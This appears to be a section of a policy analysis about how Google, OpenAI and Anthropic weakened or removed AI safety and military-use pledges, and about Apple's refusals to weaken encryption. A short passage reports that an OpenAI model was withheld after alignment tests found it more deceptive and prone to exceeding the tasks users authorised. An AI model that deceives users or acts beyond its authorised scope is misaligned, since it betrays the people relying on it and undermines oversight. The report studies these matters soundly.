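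By 4 April 2018, more than 3,100 employees had signed a letter to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, according to The Washington Times (2018). In the letter, reprinted in Global News' *Google employees ask tech giant to pull out of Pentagon AI project*, they asked him to cancel Maven and to adopt and enforce a public policy that Google would never build warfare technology. Greene had assured them that the software would not fly drones or launch weapons, but they replied that once the military had it, it could easily help with both. Microsoft and Amazon were also working on Maven, but the signatories thought Google had more to lose because billions of people trusted it with their data. They predicted lasting damage to its brand and recruitment.

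The letter eventually gathered more than 4,000 signatures, and at least a dozen employees resigned. Bloomberg's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018) reported that Greene told staff on 1 June that Google would let the contract lapse in March 2019. She said the backlash had been terrible for the company, according to a Gizmodo report quoted in Boing Boing's *Citing bad publicity and internal dissent, Google announces it won't renew contract* (2018). Her division was still pursuing another defence contract, JEDI, a Pentagon cloud deal worth up to $10 billion.

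### What the pledge ruled out

On 7 June 2018 Google published its AI Principles, which it called "concrete standards" that would govern its research and business decisions. The principles listed four kinds of application Google would not pursue. The company said it would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training, recruitment and search and rescue.

The pledge was narrower than the ban on warfare technology that employees had asked for. It covered weapons and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people or directly facilitate injury. Software that labels vehicles in drone video arguably has another main purpose, even if an officer then uses the labels to choose a target. The pledge ruled out surveillance technology only if the surveillance violated "internationally accepted norms", which Google did not define. Castelino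 (2018), in *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons*, thought it unclear whether the principles would prevent another Maven. Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch, who coordinated a campaign to ban fully autonomous weapons, welcomed the pledge anyway.

### Criticism without a sanction

In October 2018 Google dropped out of the competition for JEDI, saying it could not be sure the work would fit its principles and that it lacked some of the required government certifications. JEDI was probably the largest contract the pledge put at risk, but Google chose to withdraw and might have lost anyway.

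General Joseph Dunford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the most senior US military officer, criticised Google repeatedly. In November 2018 he told a security conference in Halifax that he had "a hard time" with companies that pursued business in China but did not want to work with the US military, Breaking Defense reported. In December he called their attitude "inexplicable", according to Reuters' *Top U.S. general urges Google to work with military* (2018). At a Senate hearing on 14 March 2019, Dunford and the acting defence secretary, Patrick Shanahan, agreed with Senator Josh Hawley that Google's work in China benefited the Chinese military. Hawley's office published his questions in *In Exchange with Hawley, Chair of Joint Chiefs* (2019).

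Two days later President Trump accused Google on Twitter of aiding the Chinese military while doing nothing for its own country, IEEE Spectrum's *Pentagon Warns Silicon Valley About Aiding Chinese Military* reported. On 27 March he met Pichai and announced that the chief executive was "totally committed to the U.S. military". He said the meeting had "ended very well", Fortune (2019) reported. Hawley wrote to Pichai the next day, asking him to explain publicly both Google's work in China and its "reluctance" to help the armed forces. The investor Peter Thiel said Google's conduct bordered on "treasonous", according to The American Legion (2019). Thiel had co-founded Palantir, which later built the platform at the centre of Maven.

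Google's critics do not seem to have gone beyond criticism, since the public record shows no formal sanction and no government contract cancelled in response. By November 2019 Google was working for the Pentagon on cybersecurity, business automation and deepfake detection. *Google Wants More Work from the Defense Department* (Tucker, 2019) reported that Kent Walker, a senior Google executive, found it "frustrating" that people thought the company opposed national security work. In December 2022 Google won a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract, according to Daily AI Bites, a site hostile to Google's military work.

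This case is hard to reconcile with the idea that a published limit or a president's hostility is enough to bring punishment. Google had publicly refused military work on principle, and Trump had attacked the company by name. He also had other complaints, since he said the meeting had covered "political fairness". An earlier version of Section 3252 had been law since January 2011, so his administration could have attempted a designation.

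Google's case probably differs from Anthropic's most importantly in what each company refused. Google gave nine months' notice that it would stop selling a service, and Greene insisted that it would honour the contract until the end. Anthropic wanted to keep selling, but on terms that would have limited how the military could use a model already inside its classified systems. The Pentagon could easily replace Google, which was not asking it to accept any conditions.

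### Removing the pledge

Google's military business grew while the pledge was in force. TIME reported that nearly 200 people at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, signed a letter in 2024 calling on Google to drop its contracts with military organisations because they believed the contracts broke its AI rules. Google's cloud business was selling technology developed at DeepMind to governments and militaries. One of its contracts, Project Nimbus, supplies AI tools to the Israeli military.

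On 4 February 2025 Google rewrote the principles and removed the list of excluded applications (SiliconANGLE, 2025), though it kept parts of the list in different wording.

| What Google said in 2018 it would not pursue | What remained in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Technologies likely to cause overall harm, unless the benefits substantially outweighed the risks | A promise to weigh benefits against risks in each case |
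| Weapons and other technologies mainly meant to injure people | Nothing |
| Surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms | No specific mention |
| Technologies whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights | A promise to stay consistent with widely accepted principles of both |

James Manyika, a Google senior vice president, and Demis Hassabis, who ran DeepMind, explained the change in the post announcing it, *Responsible AI*. They wrote that AI had grown from a niche research topic into a general-purpose technology used by billions of people, and that international bodies and democratic governments had published common frameworks since 2018, which reduced the need for a company to write its own rules. They also argued that democracies should win the global competition for AI leadership, and that companies and governments that shared democratic values should work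 together on AI that "supports national security".

These are reasons to work with governments, and the old principles already allowed that. The post named no project that the list had blocked. The weapons ban would mostly not have covered general-purpose models such as Google's Gemini, because injuring people is not their principal purpose. The deletion mattered more to employees, who lost the text they had used in 2024 to accuse management of breaking its promise.

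Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International condemned the change, and Human Rights Watch argued that it showed why voluntary principles are no substitute for binding law. Some staff also felt betrayed. The research scientist Alex Turner, writing as turntrout in *Why I left Google DeepMind*, pointed out that Hassabis and DeepMind had separately pledged in 2018 not to take part in or support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Hassabis has since said that "nothing's changed about our principles". Turner replied that this could not be true, because Hassabis co-wrote the post removing the weapons ban.

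### The terms on which Gemini entered military use

In May 2025 Google Cloud announced that the Pentagon had authorised some of Google's isolated systems for secret data and that customers could run Gemini on them at the secret and top-secret levels, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). In July the Pentagon's digital and AI office (CDAO, 2025) gave Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts with the same maximum value as Anthropic's.

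The Intercept obtained the contract documents through a lawsuit and reported on them in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). All four companies agreed to build prototypes for purposes that included improving "military advantage". Google also agreed to brief the Pentagon on how adversaries use AI and to lead seminars on deploying it responsibly. The government blacked out a section on "System Oversight" in the February 2026 amendment to OpenAI's contract. The documents released for Google had no such section, but as of September they did not include its classified agreement.

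Gemini also powered GenAI.mil, the platform that Anthropic was negotiating to join when its dispute with the Pentagon began. Constantin (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*, reported that it reached 1.5 million daily users by June 2026, six months after its launch. ChatGPT and xAI's Grok did not join until 31 August, according to Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*. Google therefore gained a large military user base while Anthropic was losing its own.

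In February 2026, the month of Hegseth's ultimatum to Anthropic, Google pulled out of a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones. It withdrew after an internal ethics review, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*. The news came out only in late April, as Google was agreeing to supply Gemini for classified work. Privately refusing on ethical grounds evidently did not stop Google from getting the larger deal. But leaving a contest is a mild refusal, since the Pentagon expects most entrants to fail, and Google gave way on the clause that Hegseth cared about.

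Google signed the classified deal on the afternoon of 27 April, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). The deal allows any lawful use and gives Google no veto. In Nolan's *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (2026), Charlie Bullock, the lawyer who had also examined OpenAI's contract, concluded that Google's terms lacked even the partial guarantee on domestic surveillance that OpenAI seemed to have obtained. Experts also told Nolan that the contract's wording on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons puts no enforceable duty on the Pentagon.

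Google had refused in 2018 to label objects in drone footage, but by 2026 it had a looser contract than OpenAI's, at least according to the published evidence. Google told the Washington Examiner that it was proud to be part of a "broad consortium" of companies supporting national security (*Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*, 2026). It could point to OpenAI and xAI, which had already signed deals with the Pentagon.

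### What staff did in 2026

Before the deal, Turner started a petition asking the chief scientist, Jeff Dean, to oppose it, and more than 250 DeepMind employees signed. Dean signed a court brief supporting Anthropic. Turner also wrote 25 pages of alternative contract language and oversight rules, and Hassabis told him to send them to two senior policy staff. According to Turner, they did nothing with the proposal before Google signed the deal.

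When news of the likely deal leaked, nearly 600 employees signed an open letter opposing it. They argued that Google could be sure of avoiding association with serious harm only by rejecting all classified work, according to IBTimes UK's *Incredibly Ashamed*. The letter eventually had about a thousand signatures. One DeepMind researcher told Nolan that many colleagues had not heard of the deal because management had never clearly announced it. *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reported that DeepMind's British staff began trying to form a union in May.

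In June a Google director resigned over the contracts, according to *Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass* (Collins, 2026). Turner had left by the summer, and the researchers Andreas Kirsch and Sofia Liguori resigned in October. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reported that Liguori had stopped working the day after Google announced the deal and used up sick leave and holiday until she quit. She told the BBC that colleagues feared reprisals, according to a Chinese summary of the interview, *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026). Google replied that it has safe channels for raising concerns and strict rules against retaliation.

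None of this changed the contract. In 2018, Google backed down within about eight weeks of the petition becoming public. In 2026, it told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the US military and would continue to do so.

### Why the pledge ended

Government pressure is a weak explanation for Google's deletion of the pledge in February 2025. The criticism from Dunford and Trump was by then almost six years old, and there is no sign that anyone in the new administration had asked Google to change its principles. The Pentagon's known demands for "all lawful uses" did not begin until that autumn.

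Staff leverage explains more. Google wanted military business in 2018 and gave up Maven because its employees made the contract too painful to keep. Employees imposed most of the penalty for breaking a public promise (*A* in the earlier bargaining model), and that penalty then fell. A former employee who had resigned over Maven told Nolan that Google had learned from the episode and closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made organising harder. Layoffs had weakened workers across the industry, and she thought companies hoped that AI might replace engineers.

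Google's staff were less able to resist the deletion, but the company also needed a reason for it. The most likely reason is competition, although Amazon and Microsoft were already competing for defence work in 2018. By 2025, however, Google had a general-purpose model that almost every office in the Pentagon could use, so staying out would have cost it far more than giving up the drone contract had. OpenAI had also dropped its ban on military use the year before. Google's post mentioned competition too, but between countries rather than companies.

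The change of president probably affected the timing. Google deleted the pledge two weeks after Trump's inauguration, when a company hoping for government work had good reason to look cooperative. But Google had won its share of the big cloud contract under Biden, and it was already selling to militaries abroad.

Politics mattered more to the terms Google accepted in April 2026. Google had watched the government blacklist Anthropic for refusing the same clause, and Nolan reported that Google could cite significant legal and business risks in refusing. Judge Lin had suspended most of the sanctions on Anthropic a month earlier, which should have reduced Google's fear of similar treatment, but the Section 4713 exclusion was still in force. No direct threat to Google has become public, but Anthropic's treatment may have been enough to persuade it to accept.

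Employees' weaker leverage was probably the decisive change, since only they had ever made Google give up military work that its management wanted. They may still have had some power in 2026, as Turner believes that Dean could have stopped the deal by threatening to resign. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reported that Dean left in August to found a start-up, but there is no public evidence that he left because of the Pentagon contract.

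## Safety pledges that OpenAI and Anthropic rewrote

OpenAI dropped a ban on military work a year before Google did, and no government is known to have demanded the change. OpenAI and Anthropic have since loosened their safety frameworks too, both adding that their safeguards may depend on what rivals do.

### OpenAI's ban on military use

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned activity with a "high risk of physical harm" and gave "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. OpenAI quietly deleted "military and warfare" that day. The new policy banned users from harming themselves or others and kept weapons development as an example. Few people noticed the change until The Intercept (2024) reported it two days later.

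OpenAI gave two explanations for the deletion. Spokesperson Niko Felix said the company had rewritten the whole document to make it clearer, but would not say whether the ban on harming others ruled out military use in general, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI no longer explicitly excludes the use of its AI systems*. A spokesperson quoted by Army Technology said OpenAI was already working with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on tools to secure open-source software. It had not been clear whether the old ban on "military" uses allowed such work.

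The DARPA explanation is more informative because it indicates that OpenAI changed its rules when they arguably prohibited a Pentagon project already under way. Palazzolo noted in *ChatGPT Coming To an Army Near You* that the narrower wording could also open up the lucrative defence market, since the military could use ChatGPT to interpret data or write code.

In terms of the earlier bargaining model, OpenAI apparently faced no penalty for keeping the ban, but it also lost very little by dropping it. The deletion caused no staff revolt like the one that forced Google out of Project Maven, so even the prospect of future military sales could have been enough reason to drop the ban.

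### OpenAI's clause about rivals

In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, that lets it lower its required safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable ones. Before doing so, OpenAI must confirm that the risk has changed and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall danger of severe harm. It must also announce the adjustment and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

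The clause relies on an argument about marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what already exists. If a terrorist can get the same help from a rival's unprotected model, OpenAI's safeguards protect the public much less. This argument is reasonable, but only if the rival's model is about as useful to the terrorist as OpenAI's.

The promise to stay safer than the rival is also weaker than it sounds, because if every developer promised only to be somewhat safer than the least careful one, the least careful one would in effect set the standard for all. The requirement to announce any adjustment is probably the most useful condition, because it would let outsiders object.

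### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework of this kind, in September 2023. The policy defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs, and required stricter safeguards for more capable models. Anthropic (2023) committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its ability to build models outpaced its ability to protect them. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

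In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a submission to the British government, Anthropic called the pause commitment "perhaps the most notable aspect" of its policy and said that it was adopting the policy unilaterally.

In a footnote to the 2023 text, Anthropic also wrote that if other companies' models pose a catastrophic risk, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". Its stated reason was to avoid a "race to the bottom". The only exception was an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. Even then, Anthropic would loosen its restrictions only after consulting governments.

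That exception soon grew. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, traces the change to the policy's second version, from October 2024. That version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if any other leading developer was about to reach a dangerous capability without equivalent protection. The clause was still in a footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which took effect that May. To use it, Anthropic would have had to acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate.

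The May 2025 version also removed theft by sophisticated insiders from the threats that ASL-3 security had to stop. Anthropic argued that the dangers at that level did not depend much on insiders stealing a model. That may be true, but the change made the standard easier to meet just before Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards the same month.

### The new wording

Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0 on 24 February 2026. The table follows the promise from the first version to the latest.

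| Version | If safeguards fall behind capabilities | If rivals do not match the safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic will "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" | No change, except in an "extreme emergency" |
| May 2025 | "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard" | "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" |
| February 2026 | Anthropic will "delay AI development and deployment as needed", but only if it has a clear lead or all close rivals have strong safeguards | The strictest safeguards are recommendations for the industry, and "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" |
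| July 2026 | As in February, but in other cases Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" | No change |

Anthropic's remaining promise to delay applies only to "highly capable" models, which its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) defined in February as models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. Anthropic promises to hold such a model back if no competitor will soon have one, or if every competitor close to having one can make a strong case that its model is safe. The promise doesn't cover a close race in which even one competitor is careless. A pause would have the greatest downside in that situation, which Anthropic called "likely enough that we want to prepare for it".

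Williams and Freund stress that Anthropic gave up future safeguards but did not lower any already in place. Under the 2025 policy, a model that could dramatically speed up AI research would have needed security capable of stopping state-backed thieves. Since February, that level of security has been only an industry-wide recommendation.

In return, Anthropic promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining the dangers of its models and its reasons for going ahead. It also promised to publish a list of safety goals and grade itself on them. It published a Risk Report in August 2026.

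Anthropic also revised its policy four more times by July. The changelog in *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, lists changes that strengthened some commitments and weakened others. In April Anthropic allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that it consults on safety policy, to request outside reviews. In July it stopped promising a fully unredacted copy of each report to all staff with regular clearance, and instead promised one to at least 200 employees.

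### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic (2026) explained the rewrite in a post published the same day. It had expected that a model crossing one of its capability thresholds would persuade governments and other companies to act, but it often could not tell whether a model had crossed one. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but it could not establish from the tests that the risk was high either. Governments had also acted slowly, in what Anthropic called an "anti-regulatory political climate". Finally, some of the safeguards needed at higher levels might be impossible for one company to achieve, and Anthropic cited the research organisation RAND, which had described its own strictest security standard as "currently not possible".

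Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the next thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to have the matching security ready by then without pausing development, potentially for years, or doing something equally drastic. He did not think Anthropic should do that while others continued.

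He also thought the old promise put pressure on risk assessment. If a company may have to stop work after admitting that a model has crossed a threshold, its staff have a reason to conclude that the model has not crossed it. This is the best argument for the rewrite, because a strict promise does little if the company bound by it also decides when it applies. But independent testers could have addressed the same problem, and the new policy requires outside review only in narrow circumstances.

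Karnofsky believes the old policy worked at ASL-3. He wrote that it led Anthropic to build stronger defences against people trying to trick Claude into helping with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic considered the cost of the ASL-3 safeguards reasonable. It therefore kept that part of its promise and rewrote the more expensive part before it took effect.

### The critics' replies

Many critics objected less to the new policy than to how Anthropic had described the old one. TIME, as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Rolls Back AI Safety Pledge*, wrote that Anthropic's leaders had for years cited the promise as evidence that they would resist market pressure. In the LessWrong comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one user recalled employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound Anthropic like Ulysses to the mast. The user argued that a company has not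 committed to pausing if it can change the commitment at any time. Another wrote that people had chosen careers based on the promise.

Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that the policy was binding. But he said he had never counted on a voluntary pause, and that the aim had been to spur companies to build safeguards and prepare the way for regulation. He also wrote that the policy had always allowed Anthropic to revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

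The critics have the better case on that last point, at least for the first year. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had recommended such an escape clause in 2023, but Anthropic's first policy rejected competitors' behaviour as an excuse except in an extreme emergency. Karnofsky is right about the text from October 2024 onward, although a footnote is a poor place for an exception to a company's best-known promise. He is also not a neutral judge, since, as one commenter pointed out, he stood to gain from Anthropic's stock market listing through his wife, Daniela Amodei, the company's president.

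Critics also worried about the effect on other developers. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and asked why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic could not. Williams and Freund feared that companies that had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's would weaken them without adding transparency. They also thought a pause would have alarmed the public far more than a report admitting high risk could.

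Even so, they came to accept the change after first reacting negatively, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. They preferred an honest retreat to a promise the company would not keep. That seems right if those were the only two options. But Anthropic conceded that no careless rival had yet put it in the position it feared, and the 2025 footnote already made an exception for that case. Anthropic could have kept the promise as its default and, if the need arose, invoked the exception and publicly explained why.

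### The same day as the Pentagon's ultimatum

Anthropic released the new policy on the day that Hegseth gave Amodei until 27 February to drop the limits on military use (Hendrix 2026, *A Timeline of the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute*). Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* treated the change as a result of the Pentagon's pressure. Duffy and Eadicicco's *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise* cites a source familiar with the matter who said the change was unrelated to the pressure.

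The source was probably right. Karnofsky had been pushing for the change for about a year, since before the Pentagon is known to have demanded "all lawful uses". Anthropic also published the new policy with a first Risk Report and a list of safety goals, which it could not have prepared in a day. The Pentagon had asked Anthropic to remove two contract terms, not to rewrite the policy. If the rewrite was meant as a concession, it failed, since the sanctions described in AP's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* (2026) came three days later.

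Pressure from Washington may still have had a less direct influence. The talks over military use had gone on for months, and Hegseth's January strategy had put speed ahead of concerns about "imperfect alignment". Anthropic cited the political climate, but it was complaining that the government would not regulate its rivals, not that anyone had threatened it. No public evidence shows that the ultimatum changed the text or its publication date.

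### How competition wears down a promise

Competition explains Anthropic's rewrite much better than state pressure does. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Suppose a company has promised to hold back a new model until its safeguards are ready, which takes *d* months. Waiting costs it *m* a month in postponed sales even if all its rivals wait too. Each of the *k* rivals that do not wait takes a further *r* a month from it. The value of breaking the promise is then

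*V* = *d* × (*m* + *k* × *r*)

If *m* is $0.2 billion and *r* is $0.3 billion, a six-month delay costs the company $1.2 billion if every rival waits, $3 billion if one does not, and $4.8 billion if two do not. If breaking its promise would cost the company the equivalent of $4 billion in lost reputation and regret (*c* + *A* in the bargaining model), it will keep the promise when one rival does not wait but break it when two do not.

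A company that gives up its promise becomes another careless rival, so the next company loses more by keeping its own. One retreat can therefore lead to others. The formula is crude, since rivals compete for many of the same customers and a company that delays for long can also lose its best researchers and its investors.

A company also has less reason to keep its promise to pause if a rival releases the same dangerous capability. The pause then does less to keep that capability out of the world, and breaking the promise probably hurts the company's reputation less, because journalists and customers tend to judge a company against its competitors.

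Anthropic rewrote its pledge because of competition it expected, before competition had forced it to. A company that foresees two careless rivals does better to drop its promise early, when critics can accuse it only of changing a document, than to wait until a dangerous model is ready and be accused of breaking its promise by releasing that model.

### The model OpenAI held back

Competitive pressure does not always override safety concerns. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it. Reuters reported on 28 September that Saachi Jain, who leads safety at the company, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to the Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November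 2026), OpenAI said its stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

OpenAI held back a finished model on safety grounds, which is good evidence that a developer can do this while rivals keep releasing theirs. The Pentagon was moving its classified work onto ChatGPT at the time, so having a military customer eager for new models did not prevent the decision.

But the decision was much easier than the pause Anthropic had promised. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the delay lasted weeks rather than years. A model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is also a worse product, and businesses might have stopped using it. A model that serves ordinary customers well but could help someone make a biological weapon would be harder to withhold, because most of the harm would fall on people who never bought it.

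### Competition and state pressure together

When a state pressures a company, officials make a demand and threaten a penalty, so the company can bargain with them or sue. Anthropic had no one to sue over the pace of its competitors and could only ask governments to set binding rules for all of them.

Customers will leave a company that lags behind whether or not it has published a pledge to delay, so publishing one adds little to the harm from competition. It mainly makes retreat more embarrassing. When the pressure comes from a state, publishing a pledge can also increase the penalty the state imposes.

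In the same week, Anthropic gave up its promise to pause but kept its two red lines even though the sanctions threatened billions of dollars in revenue. One likely reason is that the case for a pause depends more on what rivals do. A company that pauses to make the world safer loses much of its reason if everyone else carries on, while someone who believes that taking part in mass surveillance is wrong still has a reason to refuse when OpenAI agrees to sell.

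States can make a pledge a greater competitive disadvantage without threatening anyone. The Pentagon's demand for new models within 30 days of their public release favors suppliers that release often. When a government declines to regulate, the careful company bears the burden of its safeguards alone. Competition also strengthens a state's threats, because a company that has just watched its rivals drop a limit has good reason to believe an official who says it can be replaced. Hegseth used this when he told Amodei that the department had many other vendors.

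## Apple's refusals to weaken iPhone and iCloud encryption

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could each drop a pledge by editing a document, but Apple has tried to make its privacy promises harder to break by designing products that prevent it from accessing customers' data. Two governments have demanded that it undo some of that work. The US government took Apple to court in February 2016 and dropped the case six weeks later. The British government sent Apple a secret order in January 2025, and the two sides are still in court over the order that replaced it.

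### What the FBI asked Apple to build

On 2 December 2015 a terrorist attack in San Bernardino, California, killed 14 people. The next day the FBI seized the iPhone of one of the attackers, Syed Rizwan Farook. Apple gave investigators the data it held, including older backups from iCloud, its online storage service. But the phone's contents were encrypted, and only Farook's passcode would open them. The phone made the user wait after several wrong guesses and could erase its data after ten.

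The FBI wanted Apple to write a version of the iPhone's operating system without those protections and install it on Farook's phone. Apple explained in *A Message to Our Customers* (2016) that the software would also have let a computer enter the guesses electronically. A four-digit passcode has 10,000 possible values, and the phone took about 80 milliseconds to check each one, so a computer could have tried them all in under 15 minutes. A passcode of six random lowercase letters and digits would have taken up to five and a half years to guess. The tool would have left the encryption itself intact, but most people choose short passcodes, which a computer could then have guessed quickly.

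On 16 February 2016 a federal magistrate judge in California ordered Apple to help, without first hearing from the company. The order relied on the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets federal courts issue orders needed to carry out their other decisions, in this case a search warrant. In 1977 the Supreme Court had allowed a judge to use the Act to make a telephone company help the FBI record the numbers a suspect dialled. Apple replied that no court had ever forced an American company to expose its customers to a greater risk of attack.

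### The public fight

Apple published its refusal the same day, in a letter signed by its chief executive, Tim Cook. Cook described the software as a master key that could open any iPhone in someone's physical possession, and said the government could not guarantee that it would be used only once. *Apple, the FBI, and the San Bernadino iPhone* (2016), on the blog of CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton University, pointed out that Apple could make the software check the phone's serial number and run only on Farook's.

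Apple's argument about precedent was stronger. Manhattan prosecutors alone had more than 150 locked phones, and if one judge could order Apple to write the software, others could order it to adapt the software for other phones. Apple also warned that the same reading of the Act would let the government demand software to intercept messages or switch on a phone's microphone.

Apple may not have wanted a public fight. According to a New York Times passage quoted in mirimir's *Tim Cook* (2016), a security forum thread, Apple had asked the FBI to file its application under seal, but the government made it public. If so, Apple wrote its letter in response to the government's publicity, whereas Amodei refused publicly after a private ultimatum.

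In a motion filed three days after the order, the Justice Department argued that Apple was able to comply and was refusing out of concern for its business model and marketing. A published commitment can therefore hurt a company in court, because the government can describe the principle behind it as marketing.

On 19 February Donald Trump, then a candidate for the Republican presidential nomination, called for a boycott of Apple until it helped the FBI. iPhone sales fell that quarter from a year earlier, but Apple had forecast the fall in January, before the dispute began. Polls showed a divided public, even though the case concerned a mass killing. The Pew Research Center found that 51% of Americans thought Apple should unlock the phone and 38% thought it should not, while in a Reuters/Ipsos poll 46% agreed with Apple's position and 35% disagreed. The questions differed, which probably explains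 much of the gap.

Apple's staff also supported the company. On 22 February Cook thanked them for their support in a message published as *Tim Cook emails Apple employees* (2016). By contrast, thousands of Google employees opposed their management over Project Maven two years later.

On 29 February Apple won a similar case in New York, where Magistrate Judge James Orenstein refused to order it to extract data from a drug dealer's iPhone. He reasoned that Congress had considered giving the government this kind of power but had not done so, and that judges should not use the All Writs Act to grant it. The phone ran an older operating system from which Apple could extract data, as it had done for the police many times, so the ruling protected Apple's right to refuse even when it was technically able to comply. The ruling did not bind the judge in California.

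No court settled the question. On 21 March, the day before a hearing in the California case, prosecutors reported that an outside party had shown the FBI a possible way into Farook's phone. A week later they said the method had worked and they no longer needed Apple. The phone contained only information about Farook's work and nothing about the plot, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Race to unlock San Bernardino shooter’s iPhone was delayed* (2018). The government dropped the New York case in April, after someone gave it the passcode.

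### How hard the FBI had looked

FBI Director James Comey told Congress that the bureau could not open the phone without Apple's help. Amy Hess, one of his most senior officials, later worried that this had been untrue. She suspected that the head of the FBI's cryptographic unit had known another way to open it and kept quiet because he wanted to win the case against Apple.

The Justice Department's inspector general, an internal watchdog, found no evidence of that, concluding in *A Special Inquiry Regarding the Accuracy of FBI Statements* (2018) that nobody at the FBI could open the phone when Comey testified or when prosecutors first went to court. But the FBI had searched poorly for a way to open it. The cryptographic unit had asked its partners only about techniques they already possessed, and perhaps only about unclassified ones. It had not asked them to check with the outside vendors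 that the FBI regularly used.

A second unit, which worked on national security cases, had close links with those vendors. Its head told investigators that nobody had asked him for help, and that he understood there was a "line in the sand" against using classified tools in criminal cases. He started calling vendors only after a managers' meeting on 11 February, five days before prosecutors applied for the order. He already knew that one of them was almost 90% of the way to a solution but had put the work aside. The vendor finished it at his request and demonstrated the method to FBI leaders on 20 March.

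The FBI disputed this account, saying the vendor had developed the method on its own and had come forward unprompted. The inspector general thought the testimony of the officials involved contradicted the FBI's version, but said this made little difference because the FBI's leaders and the prosecutors should have known about the vendor's progress before deciding whether to take legal action.

When the case collapsed, the head of the cryptographic unit complained to his colleague, "Why did you do that for?" Hess told investigators that the phone had been the "poster child" for the FBI's wider difficulties with encryption. EFF (2018) concluded that the government had cared more about setting a precedent than about opening the phone. That seems right about the unit head, but less so about the FBI as a whole. His colleague looked for a way into the phone without being asked, Hess reported her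 own suspicions, and the government told the court about the vendor the day after the demonstration.

Apple kept its commitment, but the FBI got into the phone without Apple's help, much as the Pentagon later replaced Claude with other models. The FBI could therefore drop its demand without conceding anything on principle.

### "We will not" and "we cannot"

In 2016 Apple had no key to Farook's phone, but it refused to write software that would have made the passcode easy to guess, though it could have done so. In its letter, Apple truthfully described the software as something "we simply do not have". It also called the software "too dangerous to create", which was a judgement that a court could overrule.

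Apple had already made itself unable, rather than just unwilling, to give governments some of its users' data. Until 2014 it could extract much of the data from a locked iPhone, as it could from the phone in the New York case. Then it tied the encryption to the user's passcode. In its 2016 letter, Apple said it had put customers' data "out of our own reach". It went further in December 2022 with Advanced Data Protection (ADP), an optional setting that extends end-to-end encryption to most iCloud data, so that only users hold the keys.

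| Product | Who can unlock the data | What Apple can do with a warrant | What a state must demand to get more |
|---|---|---|---|
| iCloud with standard protection | Apple, for many kinds of data | Hand over readable data | End-to-end encrypted kinds only: a redesign |
| iPhone in 2016 | Anyone with the passcode | Hand over nothing from the phone itself | New software that removes the limits on guessing |
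| iCloud with ADP | Only the user's trusted devices, for most data | Hand over encrypted data it cannot read | A redesign or withdrawal of the service |

Technical inability to comply makes a commitment stronger because breaking it takes more than one person's decision. If Apple holds a key, an official with a warrant can get a customer's data from a small legal team within days, and nobody else needs to know. Without the key, Apple has to rebuild a product that millions of people use in order to comply. Engineers must write and test the change, outside researchers may spot it, and every customer becomes less secure. These consequences raise *c*, the company's loss from giving way in the earlier bargaining model, even if the public never hears about the change.

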